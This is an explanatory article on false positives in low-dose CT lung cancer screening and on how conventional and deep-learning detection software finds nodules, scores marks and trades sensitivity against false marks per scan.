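# False positives and reliability of deep-learning software for detecting lung nodules on low-dose CT screening

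## What counts as a false positive on a screening scan?

Lung cancer screening is the search for early tumours in people who have no symptoms but are at high risk, mostly because they smoke or used to. The usual test is low-dose CT (LDCT), a chest CT scan that uses less radiation than normal. The average dose was about 1.5 millisieverts in the largest trial, compared with roughly 8 for an ordinary diagnostic chest CT. A radiologist checks the images for nodules, which are roughly round opacities in the lung, at most 3 cm across. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software can help by marking places where a nodule may be. Newer products use convolutional neural networks, models that learn to recognise patterns from example images. People complain of "false positives" in both screening programmes and the software, but they do not always mean the same error.

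### Who gets screened, and what turns up

The US reference guideline is *Lung Cancer* (2021), in which the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel on preventive care, recommends a yearly scan for adults aged 50 to 80 who have at least 20 pack-years of smoking (a pack a day for 20 years, or the equivalent) and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Stempniak, in *Nearly 25% of eligible Americans now screened for lung cancer*, put the share of eligible Americans who get screened at 24.4% in November 2026, up from 18.2% in 2022. In Europe, *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT* (Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues, 2025) lists Poland, Croatia and the United Kingdom among the countries that run a national programme or are setting one up.

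Nodules are far more common than lung cancer on screening scans. *Pulmonary nodules* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from several countries. Of 7,956 people at health check-ups in Japan, 26.3% had a nodule and 0.44% had lung cancer at the first screening. Among 6,406 people aged 45 and older at a Korean hospital, the figures were 35.0% and 0.36%. Lung cancer is more common in heavy smokers than in people at general check-ups, but even in heavy smokers, benign nodules far outnumber tumours.

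Many harmless processes leave a small round spot in the lung. An old infection can leave a granuloma, a knot of inflammatory tissue. A hamartoma is a benign overgrowth of normal tissue. Some nodules are patches of inflammation that clear within weeks, and many are ordinary lymph nodes inside the lung. Snoeckx and colleagues report that nodules along the fissures between the lobes, which are typically lymph nodes, account for up to 28% of those seen at screening. Radiologists also sort nodules by density. A solid nodule hides the vessels behind it, while a subsolid nodule is partly or wholly hazy, with vessels visible through the hazy part. Haziness alone does not show whether a nodule is cancer. In a large international screening cohort cited by Ye and colleagues, 73 of 2,392 people with a purely hazy nodule (3.1%) turned out to have lung cancer.

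A small tumour and a small granuloma often look too similar to tell apart on a single scan. Growth is better evidence, so doctors usually repeat the scan some months later if a nodule is doubtful.

### The National Lung Screening Trial

The best-known numbers on false positives come from the US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST). Between 2002 and 2004, the trial enrolled 53,454 current and former heavy smokers aged 55 to 74 and randomly assigned them to three yearly LDCT scans or three yearly chest X-rays. The death rate from lung cancer was 20% lower in the LDCT group.

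Under the trial's protocol, a scan was positive if it showed any non-calcified nodule of at least 4 mm or some other abnormality suspicious for cancer. By this definition, 18,146 LDCT scans (24.2%) were positive. Of these, 649 led to a diagnosis of lung cancer. The other 17,497 were false positives, which made up 96.4% of positive scans and 23.3% of all LDCT scans.

Among positive scans with complete records in people without cancer, 97% led to no invasive procedure. But 66 led to a needle biopsy, 227 to a bronchoscopy (an examination of the airways with a camera) and 164 to surgery, counting only the most invasive procedure for each scan.

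The rate also depended on the rule for calling a scan positive. The share of positive scans fell from 27.9% in the second round to 16.8% in the third, mainly because under the protocol, radiologists could now class a suspicious nodule as a minor finding if it had stayed the same over all three rounds.

Oudkerk, Devaraj and colleagues (2017) objected to how the NLST counted false positives in *European Position Statement on Lung Cancer Screening*. The NLST treated everyone who had a repeat scan before the next yearly one as positive, whereas the Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial and two other European trials counted only people whom they referred to a lung specialist for further investigation and who turned out not to have cancer. Oudkerk and colleagues argued that an early repeat scan should not count as a false positive, because the chance of physical harm is very low and the distress passes.

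The accuracy figures in the USPSTF review show how much the definition of a positive result matters. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test finds, and specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative. In the NLST, sensitivity was 93.1% and specificity was 76.5%, with cancer in 3.3% of positive screens. In NELSON, sensitivity was 59% and specificity was 95.8%, with cancer in 43.5% of positive screens. Screening lowered lung cancer deaths in both trials, and the task force attributed the differences in accuracy largely to the trials' different definitions of a positive result and different protocols.

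For judging detection software, it is more useful to define a false positive broadly, as a screening result that leads the programme to send a person without lung cancer for extra scans or tests. Oudkerk and colleagues are right that a repeat scan is a much smaller harm than a needless operation, but it still involves radiation, scanner time and some months of waiting, and it is the most common result of reporting an extra nodule.

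### The size rules

Since the NLST, protocols have raised the limit at which a nodule becomes actionable, meaning large or suspicious enough to call for an early repeat scan or further tests. The current American scheme is *Lung RADS 2022* (2022), a reporting table from the American College of Radiology (ACR). It gives size limits both as the mean of a nodule's long and short diameters and as volumes. European protocols mainly use volume, which software calculates after outlining the nodule in three dimensions. A sphere of diameter d has volume πd³/6, so a diameter of 6 mm corresponds to 113 mm³, and a volume of 100 mm³ to a diameter of about 5.8 mm.

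The European position statement's limits of 100 and 300 mm³ go back to NELSON. Nodules under 100 mm³ carried no added cancer risk at the first screening in that trial, as Oudkerk and colleagues noted, and Snoeckx and colleagues trace the upper limit to a later analysis of its data. The newest of the three schemes is the one that Snoeckx and colleagues wrote for the European Society of Thoracic Imaging (ESTI). For a solid nodule without special features on a person's first screening scan, the rules are these:

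| Protocol | Wait for next routine scan | Early repeat scan | Referral or work-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung-RADS v2022 | under 6 mm (113 mm³) | 6 to under 8 mm: at 6 months; 8 to under 15 mm: at 3 months | 15 mm (1,767 mm³) or more |
| European position statement, 2017 | under 100 mm³ | 100 to 300 mm³ | over 300 mm³ |
| ESTI, 2025 | under 100 mm³ | 100 to under 250 mm³: at 6 months; 250 to under 500 mm³: at 3 months | 500 mm³ or more |

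Other features can move a nodule between columns. Under the ESTI rules, a suspicious shape, such as a spiky edge, moves it up one category, while fat, a benign pattern of calcification or the typical look of a lymph node returns the person to yearly screening. For a subsolid nodule, the solid part matters most, and both ESTI and Lung-RADS allow a year before the next scan if the nodule is purely hazy and under 30 mm. Both schemes set stricter limits for new nodules, starting at about 4 mm. A measurement error of about a millimetre can also move a nodule across a limit.

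A solid nodule 9 mm across has a volume of about 382 mm³. Under Lung-RADS, the person has a repeat scan after three months and the screen is positive, because the ACR counts every category 3 or 4 result as positive, even if the follow-up is a repeat scan. Under the 2017 European limits, the person goes to a specialist team. Under the ESTI rules, the person has a repeat scan at three months, but the result is classified as "indeterminate". A 5 mm nodule was positive in the NLST but is negative under all three systems.

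Higher limits produce fewer false-positive screens but miss more cancers. The USPSTF review cites a reanalysis of the NLST scans in which applying Lung-RADS raised specificity and lowered sensitivity. False positives still occur with the higher limits. The ACR estimates that about 15% of screened people fall into categories 3 and 4. In a retrospective study of more than 9,000 patients at five US health systems, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 16% of LDCT scans showed abnormalities and 1.5% of the patients were diagnosed with lung cancer within 12 months. Sensitivity was 93% and specificity 84%. On those figures, roughly nine in ten people with an abnormal scan did not have cancer.

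### False marks and false-positive screens

None of the numbers so far concern software. When developers report "false positives", they usually mean false marks, which are places where the software marked a nodule and the reference standard has none. The reference standard for judging marks is usually a panel of radiologists who have read the same scans. A false-positive screen is judged instead by whether the person turns out to have lung cancer, which takes a biopsy or months to years of follow-up to establish.

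A screen can be a false positive even when the software's mark is correct. For example, the software may mark a 9 mm granuloma, which the panel agrees is a nodule. The radiologist reports it, and when the person returns three months later, it has not grown. A false mark leads to a false-positive screen only if the radiologist mistakes it for an actionable nodule. For example, the software may mark a blood vessel that runs straight through the image plane and looks round on a single slice. The radiologist scrolls through the neighboring slices, sees a tube and dismisses the mark within seconds, and the person never hears about it.

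Reducing false marks does not necessarily reduce false-positive screens. The NLST investigators thought that the vast majority of their false positives were probably lymph nodes and granulomas, which are real nodules, so a perfect nodule detector would mark them all. Better detection can even increase false-positive screens, because most of the extra nodules a sensitive system finds will be benign, and some of those will be large enough to need a repeat scan. Telling benign nodules from malignant ones would reduce the number, but that is a separate task from finding them.

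### How evaluators score the marks

A sensitivity figure means little until one knows what the evaluators counted. Per person, it is usually the share of people with cancer whose screen was positive. For detection software it is more often the share of nodules that the software marked:

sensitivity = nodules with a correct mark ÷ nodules in the reference standard

Specificity has no such counterpart at the level of the nodule. It needs a countable set of negatives, and nobody can say how many places in a lung are "not a nodule". Evaluators report the average number of false marks per scan in its place:

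false marks per scan = all false marks ÷ number of scans

The exact rules for a hit vary. A widely known set comes from LUNA16, a public competition for nodule-detection algorithms described in *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (Setio, Traverso and colleagues, 2016). A mark is a hit if it is no farther from the centre of a reference nodule than that nodule's radius. Several marks on one nodule count as one hit. Marks on what the organisers called "irrelevant findings", such as nodules under 3 mm or nodules that only one or two of the four radiologists had annotated, count neither as hits nor as false marks. Without that exemption, the same software would have more false marks per scan.

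The software also gives each mark a score that estimates how closely the spot resembles a nodule, with higher scores for closer resemblance. Whoever sets up the software picks a threshold and hides every mark that scores below it. A lower threshold catches more nodules but also lets through more false marks. The free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against false marks per scan at different thresholds.

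To compare algorithms by a single number, Setio and colleagues used the competition performance metric (CPM), the average sensitivity at seven set points on the FROC curve. If S(f) is the sensitivity at f false marks per scan, then

CPM = [S(1/8) + S(1/4) + S(1/2) + S(1) + S(2) + S(4) + S(8)] ÷ 7

The competition performance metric (CPM) averages the software's sensitivity at seven points on a curve, ranging from one false mark per eight scans to eight per scan, and weights each point equally. A radiologist who uses the software at a fixed threshold works at only one point on that curve, so two products with the same CPM can perform quite differently in use.

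### An invented example

In a hypothetical scan, a panel of radiologists finds three solid nodules: A (9 mm), B (5 mm) and C (4 mm). The software makes five marks and misses C. Later follow-up confirms that the person does not have lung cancer.

| Mark | Score | What is there | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Nodule A | Hit |
| 2 | 0.80 | Blood vessel | False mark |
| 3 | 0.70 | Nodule B | Hit |
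| 4 | 0.50 | Scar | False mark |
| 5 | 0.30 | Blood vessel | False mark |

When the software shows every mark, sensitivity is 2/3, or 67%, with three false marks per scan. A threshold of 0.6 leaves marks 1 to 3, which keeps sensitivity at 67% and cuts the false marks to one. A threshold of 0.9 leaves only mark 1, which removes all false marks but lowers sensitivity to 33%. Each threshold's sensitivity and number of false marks per scan give one point on the FROC curve.

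The CPM is the average, over seven points, of the best sensitivity that stays within each point's permitted number of false marks. A single scan cannot have a fraction of a false mark, so the points at 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 allow none, and the sensitivity at each is 1/3. At 1, 2, 4 and 8, the sensitivity is 2/3. The CPM is therefore (3 × 1/3 + 4 × 2/3) ÷ 7, or about 0.52. Real evaluations pool hundreds of scans, so the average number of false marks per scan can be a fraction.

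If the evaluators count only actionable nodules, the reference standard shrinks to nodule A under Lung-RADS, and sensitivity rises to 100%. The nodule at mark 3 is then outside the reference standard, so the mark becomes a fourth false mark unless the evaluators exempt small nodules.

The radiologist dismisses marks 2, 4 and 5, reports nodule A and, following Lung-RADS, orders a repeat scan at three months. Counted per person, this is one false-positive screen, and it lowers the programme's specificity. The false marks did not contribute to that result, and the software may not have either, since a radiologist could well have spotted a 9 mm nodule without help.

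### Three ways to read with the software

Whether anyone can tell what the software contributed depends on when the radiologist sees its marks. In second-reader mode, the radiologist reads the scan alone, then looks at the software's marks. In concurrent-reader mode, the marks are visible from the start. In first-reader mode, the software processes each scan first, and nobody reads the ones it classifies as negative.

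Second-reader mode gives the clearest comparison because the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the software's marks. If a nodule is added to the report only after the marks appear, any repeat scan ordered for it can be attributed to the software. Concurrent reading provides no unaided opinion, so researchers need a separate reading of the same scans without the software. First-reader mode introduces a more serious error, negative misclassification, in which a scan is called negative although the reference standard finds an actionable nodule. A radiologist working alongside the software may still catch a nodule it missed, but in first-reader mode that nodule goes unseen at least until the next scan.

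## How does the software find nodules, and how were neural networks meant to cut false alarms?

A chest CT scan is a stack of a few hundred slices containing tens of millions of small volume elements called voxels. Each voxel holds one number, the density of the tissue at that point in Hounsfield units (HU). Air is about −1000 HU, water is 0, and soft tissue such as a blood vessel or a solid nodule is usually a little above 0. Healthy lung is mostly air, so solid nodules and blood vessels both appear as bright spots on a dark background.

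Detection software turns this block of numbers into a short list of places, each with a score. According to Setio and colleagues, the software typically prepares the scan, restricts the search to the lungs, collects candidates (places that might be nodules), and then discards most of them. Earlier CAD and neural networks largely share these steps, but in earlier CAD an engineer described a nodule as a set of measurements, while a neural network learns the description from scans that radiologists have labelled.

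### Earlier CAD, step by step

The software first outlines the lungs. Lung tissue is much darker than the chest wall, so a density threshold finds most of the outline, and smoothing then closes the holes that vessels leave in it. This excludes the ribs, heart and muscle from the search.

Next comes the candidate search. For the LUNA16 competition, Setio and colleagues gathered candidates from five published systems, whose designers had quite different ideas of how to look for a nodule. A system from 2009 relied on surface shape. At each voxel it computed the two principal curvatures, k₁ and k₂, which measure how sharply a surface bends in its most and least curved directions. From these it derived a shape index:

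SI = (2/π) × arctan[(k₁ + k₂) ÷ (k₁ − k₂)]

A ball bends equally in both directions, so k₁ − k₂ approaches zero, the fraction grows without limit and the index reaches 1. A tube bends in only one direction, so k₂ is zero and the index is 0.5. The software also computed the curvedness, √(k₁² + k₂²), which is high for small, tightly curved objects and low for gentle bulges. Voxels that passed thresholds on both measures became seeds. The software grew each seed into a cluster using looser thresholds, merged clusters within 3 voxels of each other, and took the centre of each remaining cluster as a candidate.

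Hazy nodules need a different search because they are much less dense. A system for subsolid nodules kept voxels between −750 and −300 HU. Voxels at the edge of any vessel can fall in the same range because they average the densities of vessel and air. The software therefore removed structures thinner than about 3 voxels, then dropped anything smaller than 34 mm³, the volume of a ball 4 mm across. A third system looked for large solid nodules, which the other two could miss, by keeping clusters denser than −300 HU with a diameter of 8 to 40 mm. A fourth had separate filters for isolated nodules, nodules attached to vessels and nodules attached to the lung's lining. A fifth used several methods, including one that simulated ant colonies moving through the bright voxels and leaving trails of "pheromone", which the software then thresholded.

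Combining such searches catches more nodules but produces a very long list of candidates. Khan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Deep Learning Based Lung Nodule Classification Through Optimized Adaptive Intensity Correction*, report that the LUNA16 candidate file lists more than 550,000 locations. That is about 620 for each of the 888 scans, which together contain only 1,186 reference nodules.

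The last step was to measure each candidate and classify it. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis Systems for Lung Cancer*, a review of these methods, lists many of these measurements, called features. One group used volume, roundness, diameters in two directions and distance from the chest wall. Another used compactness, average density and the thickness of any connecting vessels. A conventional classifier then used the features to decide whether the candidate was a nodule. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, finds the training candidates with the most similar measurements and assigns the most common label among them.

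Earlier CAD often used machine learning too, but the classifier could learn only how to weigh measurements that people had already chosen. If a nodule and a vessel fork had the same volume, roundness and density, no classifier could tell them apart from those measurements.

### Why vessels, scars and the pleura caused false marks

A straight vessel is fairly easy to reject because it is a tube. Where a vessel forks or two vessels cross, the surface bulges in several directions, and the local measurements come closer to those of a ball. Density doesn't help distinguish a vessel from a solid nodule because both are soft tissue.

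*Deep Learning Techniques to Diagnose Lung Cancer* names fibrosis, or scarring, alongside blood vessels as a common look-alike for nodules. A scar can be compact, dense and separate from any vessel, so it can pass every test that engineers devised for nodules. A radiologist may recognise it because it pulls on the surrounding tissue or flattens out over several slices, but these signs are hard to express as measurements.

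The pleura, the thin lining of the lungs and chest wall, causes problems even earlier, when the software outlines the lung. A nodule that touches the pleura is as dense as the wall behind it, so a simple density threshold places the nodule outside the lung, where the software doesn't search. Engineers could expand the outline to recover these nodules, but it then also took in bits of chest wall and thickened pleura. The same review describes a 2005 system that found 81.25% of nodules next to the pleura, with 8.29 false marks per scan, and 83.9% of other nodules, with 3.47 false marks per scan.

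Stricter rules had a cost as well. If the software rejects everything with a vessel attached, it loses the nodules that grow beside vessels.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning in CT Images*, report that feature-based systems have historically produced 0.7 to 74.4 false marks per scan, with sensitivity from 38% to 100%. These ranges are wide partly because the systems used different thresholds. One method in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis Systems for Lung Cancer*, tested on just eight scans, produced 1.3 false marks per scan at 80% sensitivity, 5.6 at 90% and 165 at 100%. Detecting the last tenth of the nodules added about 160 false marks per scan, bringing the total well above the range that Xu and colleagues report.

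Some of the old figures are also easy to misread. The same review lists a system with 80% sensitivity and 0.87 false marks per section (a single slice). The test set had 3,556 sections from 82 examinations, so the system averaged about 38 false marks per scan.

Good results also did not necessarily carry over to other scans. In their review, *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules*, Shaukat, Raja and Frangi (2019) concluded that detection systems were often optimised for particular datasets and could detect only one or two types of nodule.

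### What a 3D convolution computes

A convolutional neural network replaces the engineer's list of features with a large number of small filters. A filter is a block of numbers called weights, often 3 × 3 × 3. The software lays the filter over a block of voxels of the same size, multiplies each voxel by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and a constant, and writes the result into a new block at the central position. It then moves the filter along by one voxel and repeats the calculation:

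y(i, j, k) = b + Σ w(p, q, r) × x(i + p, j + q, k + r)

Here x is the scan, w is the filter, b is the constant, and the sum runs over p, q and r from −1 to 1, which makes 27 products. The network usually sets negative results to zero before passing them on.

A 3D filter can distinguish a tiny nodule from a vessel that looks identical on a single slice, which no 2D filter applied to that slice could do. For example, a filter could assign weights of −1, 2 and −1 to three voxels at the same position in neighbouring slices, with bright tissue counting as 1 and dark lung as 0. A nodule that is bright only in the middle slice gives 2, while a vessel running through all three slices gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0.

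Each filter uses the same weights across the whole scan. As Xu and colleagues explain, this sharing takes advantage of similar structures occurring in different places, and it means the number of weights does not depend on the size of the image. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter has 27 weights and a constant, while a single output with its own weight for every voxel in a scan of 300 slices, each 512 × 512, would need about 79 million weights.

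One layer of a network applies dozens of filters, and each filter in the next layer works on all of the resulting blocks. Two successive layers of 3 × 3 × 3 filters cover a region 5 voxels wide. Between layers, the network often shrinks the blocks by keeping only the largest value in each group of neighbouring voxels (max pooling). A later filter can therefore draw on a region several centimetres across, which is enough to distinguish a round object with no vessel leading into it from a bulge on a vessel.

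The software learns the network's weights through training, starting from random values or from the weights of a network that developers trained for another task. It compares the network's output with the radiologists' labels, computes an error called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many thousands of adjustments, the filters detect image features that help the network match the labels.

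### From scores to marks

Some networks score every voxel. In the V-Net that Xu and colleagues used, one half of the network shrinks the scan step by step and the other half enlarges it again. Connections between the halves carry fine detail across, so the output can be precise in position and also take the surroundings into account. The software can then join neighbouring high-scoring voxels into a candidate.

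Other networks output boxes. At each point of a coarse grid, the network starts from a few preset boxes of different sizes and computes a score for each, along with a correction to its position and size. *Tri-Reader* (Tushar and Lo, 2026) used a box detector called RetinaNet on chunks of 192 × 192 × 80 voxels, or roughly 13 × 13 × 10 cm of the chest. With a grid point every 4 voxels and three preset sizes (illustrative numbers), one chunk would yield 138,240 boxes.

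Several of those boxes will usually land on the same nodule. The standard remedy is non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes all others that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. It measures overlap as

overlap = volume shared by both boxes ÷ total volume they cover

If two boxes, each a cube 8 mm on a side, are offset by 2 mm along one axis, they share 384 of 640 mm³, an overlap of 0.6. If they are offset by 2 mm along all three axes, they share 216 of 808 mm³, and the overlap falls to 0.27. In the second case, a limit of 0.5 would leave two marks on one nodule. A much lower limit avoids this but may delete the mark on one of two real nodules close together.

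When a network works on flat images, the software has to combine its boxes into 3D candidates. In *High precision localization of pulmonary nodules on chest CT*, Chillakuru, Kranen and colleagues (2021) discarded boxes that scored below 0.1 and grouped the rest into clusters. They counted two boxes as neighbours if they were no more than 10 mm apart, and required at least four boxes to form a cluster.

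A box is also a poor measure of a nodule's size. In that study, the boxes around correctly found nodules averaged 9.29 mm across, while the nodules averaged 4.94 mm. Under Lung-RADS, an error that large could mean a repeat scan at three months instead of a routine yearly scan. Software that reports sizes needs a separate step to outline the nodule.

### Training when almost everything is background

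Of the 138,240 boxes in the invented example, perhaps ten would cover a nodule. A network that gave every box a low score would be right more than 99.9% of the time but would find no nodules. Developers therefore have to train the network so that the many background boxes don't outweigh the few that cover nodules.

One way is to change the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log(p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer for a box. A confident correct answer costs little and a confident mistake costs a lot. But a small cost multiplied by a hundred thousand easy boxes is still large. Focal loss, which Chillakuru and colleagues used for this reason, multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that nearly vanishes for easy boxes:

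FL(p) = −α (1 − p)^γ log(p)

The constant α balances nodules against background, and γ sets how strongly the formula discounts easy cases. With γ = 0 and α = 1, the formula is ordinary cross-entropy.

In this example, the network already classifies 100,000 background boxes correctly, with p = 0.99, and is about to miss ten nodules, with p = 0.1. γ is 2 and α is 1.

| | Loss per box, cross-entropy | Total | Loss per box, focal | Total |
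|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 easy background boxes | 0.010 | 1,005 | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| 10 hard nodules | 2.30 | 23 | 1.87 | 18.7 |

Easy background boxes make up about 98% of the loss under cross-entropy, so training adjusts the network's weights mostly in response to boxes it already classifies correctly. Focal loss reduces the easy background's share of the loss to about half a percent.

Another way to cut false alarms is to choose the background examples more carefully. In hard-negative mining, developers train a detector, run it over the training scans, and collect the places it wrongly marked. Tushar and Lo took regions that their detector consistently predicted as nodules but that were not nodules according to the reference labels. They added these to the training examples and trained a second detector with the same architecture, which gave it many more examples of the structures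 that had caused false marks. *Automated Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2019) describes an online version, which selects hard examples during training.

Hard-negative mining depends on correct labels. If the annotators missed a real nodule and the detector found it, the method adds that nodule to the training set as an example of what to reject. This is a real possibility with the LUNA16 scans, in which Setio and colleagues found nodules that the original readers had missed.

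Drawing background examples at random is easier, but most of them will be trivial to classify. Khan and colleagues balanced their LUNA16 candidates this way and reached up to 99.0% accuracy at telling nodules from other candidates. But there are about 620 candidates per scan, so if 1% of the non-nodules passed, there would still be about six false marks per scan.

### How a second network re-examines each candidate

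Neural networks first proved useful as replacements for the old classifier. In LUNA16, the leading entries as of late 2016 used convolutional networks to sort the supplied candidates, which conventional search methods had found. Later systems also used a network to find candidates.

The software uses separate networks to find candidates and to reject false ones because the two tasks have different requirements. The candidate network has to search the whole lung, so Xu and colleagues kept it small for speed and tuned it to miss as few nodules as possible. The classifier examines only a few dozen places per scan, so it can use more computation on each. In *Pulmonary nodules detection based on multi-scale attention networks*, the software cuts out a cube of 48 × 48 × 48 voxels around each candidate, and a 3D network classifies the cube by whether it contains a nodule.

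A small cube shows a small nodule in detail but may cut off the vessel that would have shown a mark to be false, while a large cube includes the surroundings but leaves a small nodule filling very little of it. Xu and colleagues, following an earlier design, ran three networks on regions of 20 × 20 × 6, 30 × 30 × 10 and 40 × 40 × 26 voxels, then took a weighted sum of their probabilities.

Gruetzemacher, Gupta and Paradice (2018) trained and tested two 3D networks on 888 public scans. Their paper, *3D deep learning for detecting pulmonary nodules in CT scans*, reports results for each stage separately, so readers can follow what happens to the nodules. AuntMinnie's *AI spots lung nodules on CT, with low false-positive rate* (2018) describes the system as an adaptation of U-Net, a network that, like V-Net, scores every voxel.

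The candidate network found 94.77% of the nodules, with 30.39 false marks per scan. The classifier then kept 94.21% of the nodules that it received and cut the false marks to 1.789 per scan. The sensitivity of the whole system is the product of the two:

0.9477 × 0.9421 = 0.893

This agrees with the 89.29% that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report. The higher figure, 94.21%, leaves out every nodule that never reached the classifier.

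| For every 1,000 nodules | Nodules still on the list | Nodules lost at this step | False marks per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the candidate network | 948 | 52 | 30.39 |
| After the classifier | 893 | 55 | 1.789 |

The classifier removed about 94% of the false marks, but it also lost slightly more nodules than the candidate network did. If the scans contained the usual 1,186 reference nodules, the classifier raised the share of marks that were correct from about 4% to about 40%.

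A better classifier could recover the 55 nodules lost at the second step but not the 52 lost before it, so no classifier could raise the whole system's sensitivity above 94.77%. This is why Xu and colleagues wanted the sensitivity of the candidate search to be as close to 100% as possible, even if that meant more false marks. Some kinds of nodule are also more likely to be lost than others. According to AuntMinnie, many algorithms at the time still had trouble with low-density nodules and with those attached to vessels or the pleura, as earlier CAD had.

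### 2D, 3D and single-stage designs

3D networks need a lot of memory, and Xu and colleagues add that the larger number of weights requires more training data. Many designers have therefore used flat images. *Design of lung nodules segmentation and recognition algorithm based on deep learning* describes a multi-view system that takes three planes through each candidate: axial (across the body), coronal (as seen from the front) and sagittal (from the side). It passes each plane through a 2D network and merges the results. A vessel that looks round in one plane usually looks like a tube in another.

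Chillakuru and colleagues used a variant of this idea for the search itself. Their software replaced single slices with projections in which each pixel shows the brightest voxel along a line through 25 mm of tissue. A vessel lying in the plane of the projection appears as a long streak, while a nodule remains a spot. A vessel perpendicular to the plane also appears as a spot, so they made projections in both the axial and the coronal direction. Because the projections were two-dimensional, they could also start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

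They reported only 0.04 false marks per scan, but this is not comparable with the other figures in this section because their software was meant to relocate nodules that a radiologist had already reported. It used the slice number from the trial's records to choose the nearest candidate. Even with that help, it found 57% of the nodules at this setting.

A single-stage design omits the separate classifier. Xie (2018), in *Towards Single-phase Single-stage Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Chest CT Imaging*, contrasted it with the two-phase approach that most systems had followed. Confusingly, computer scientists also describe box detectors as one-stage or two-stage. RetinaNet is one-stage because it scores its boxes directly, while Faster R-CNN is two-stage because it first proposes regions and then classifies them within the same network. Either can serve as the candidate network in a larger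 system. Chillakuru and colleagues added a further filter after RetinaNet, and *Automated Pulmonary Nodule Detection* put 3D classifiers after a 3D detector and used both to calculate the final score.

| Design | What the network works on | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D multi-view | Slices or projections in two or more directions | Needs less memory and can reuse networks trained on photographs | Has only part of the 3D context |
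| 3D two-stage | Large 3D chunks, then a small cube around each candidate | Can spend more computation on doubtful places | Each network loses some nodules |
| 3D single-stage | Large 3D chunks only | One pass, with no second filter to lose nodules | One network must both search and reject |

Khan and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that early 2D networks often lacked context between slices and produced more false marks, and that 3D networks improved on them. This is plausible because 3D networks process neighbouring slices together, but the systems they compare also differ in training data and many other ways. The drawbacks in the table are tendencies, and a good 2D system can outperform a poor 3D one.

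### What the score threshold trades

Every design produces a list of scored candidates, and someone has to choose the score above which a candidate is marked as a nodule. *Validation of a deep learning computer aided system* reports how this choice affected one product's results in routine patients. At its most sensitive setting, the software found 95.9% of nodules but made 10.9 false marks per scan, which the study describes as unworkable in clinical practice. At one to two false marks per scan, which the study describes as more acceptable, sensitivity was between 82.3% and 89.0%.

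Tushar and Lo published the counts they used to choose their threshold. The following figures are for 354 validation scans, containing 572 annotated nodules, from a screening programme at Duke University. "Candidates" includes correct detections.

| Threshold | Candidates | Candidates per scan | Nodules missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,168 | 11.8 | 29 |
| 0.20 | 3,050 | 8.6 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2,335 | 6.6 | 48 |

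Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 removed 1,118 candidates and lost six more nodules, or about 186 candidates per nodule lost. Raising it again to 0.50 removed another 715 candidates and lost 13 more nodules, or 55 per nodule. Nearly all the lowest-scoring candidates are false marks, so removing them loses few nodules. At higher scores, nodules and look-alikes are harder to separate, so removing the same number of false marks loses more nodules. Tushar and Lo chose a threshold of 0.20.

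The CPM hardly changed over this range (0.643 at the lowest threshold and 0.650 at the others in the table), although the number of missed nodules rose by two-thirds.

The right threshold depends on how the software is used. A fairly low one may be tolerable in second-reader mode, but a high one in first-reader mode risks false negatives.

### What the networks were supposed to improve

Neural networks were proposed to address the weaknesses of earlier CAD. *Automatic detection of pulmonary nodules on CT images with YOLOv3* lists high false-positive rates and the effort of annotating features as the problems that had remained since the 1980s. Networks were meant to produce fewer false marks at the same sensitivity, make hand-designed features unnecessary, and process a scan quickly enough for routine use.

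The number of false marks per scan fell, but by less than a comparison of extremes suggests. Some earlier systems already produced only about one per scan, but had difficulty keeping the rate that low while finding most of the nodules. The eight-scan example produced 5.6 false marks per scan at 90% sensitivity, whereas the system from Gruetzemacher and colleagues produced 1.8 at 89%. The scans and reference standards were different, so the comparison shows the direction of the change better than its size.

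Engineers stopped designing features, but they needed far more labelled scans, and the labels came to determine what the software would find. Xu and colleagues tested a network trained on LUNA16 on 111 patients from their own hospital in Nanjing. It found 38.44% of the nodules, with 0.68 false marks per scan. They thought the main reason it missed so many was that nodules under 3 mm are labelled as irrelevant in LUNA16, while their own panel had labelled nodules of every size. The network found only 9.26% of those under 3 mm.

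They then retrained it on 887 patients from the same hospital, in whom radiologists and software together had identified 10,122 nodules. Sensitivity rose to 93.09%, with 1.64 false marks per scan, and for nodules under 3 mm it rose to 89.74%. As advocates of deep learning had promised, no one had to design a new feature for tiny nodules. But three radiologists had to read all the scans, and two senior colleagues had to decide what counted as a nodule. The test patients also came from the same hospital as the new training data, so the result does not show how well the retrained network would work at other hospitals.

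Finding more nodules under 3 mm probably would not help a screening programme, since no current protocol calls for action on a solid nodule that small. The original LUNA16 labels may have been closer to what is useful for screening.

The network in Nanjing took an average of 4 seconds of computing time per patient. This figure does not measure whether the radiologist finishes any sooner.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

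The basic designs are still in use. *A Novel Deep Learning-Based (3D U-Net Model) Automated Pulmonary Nodule Detection Tool* (Mahajan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 3D U-Net. *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* (2026) uses a RetinaNet trained on LUNA16 as its test model.

The most obvious new addition is the transformer, which cuts the image into pieces and uses a calculation called attention to relate each piece to all the others, however far apart they are. Convolutions need many layers to combine information from distant tissue. In principle, the transformer's wider context could help the software follow a vessel across the lung and recognise that a bright spot is part of it.

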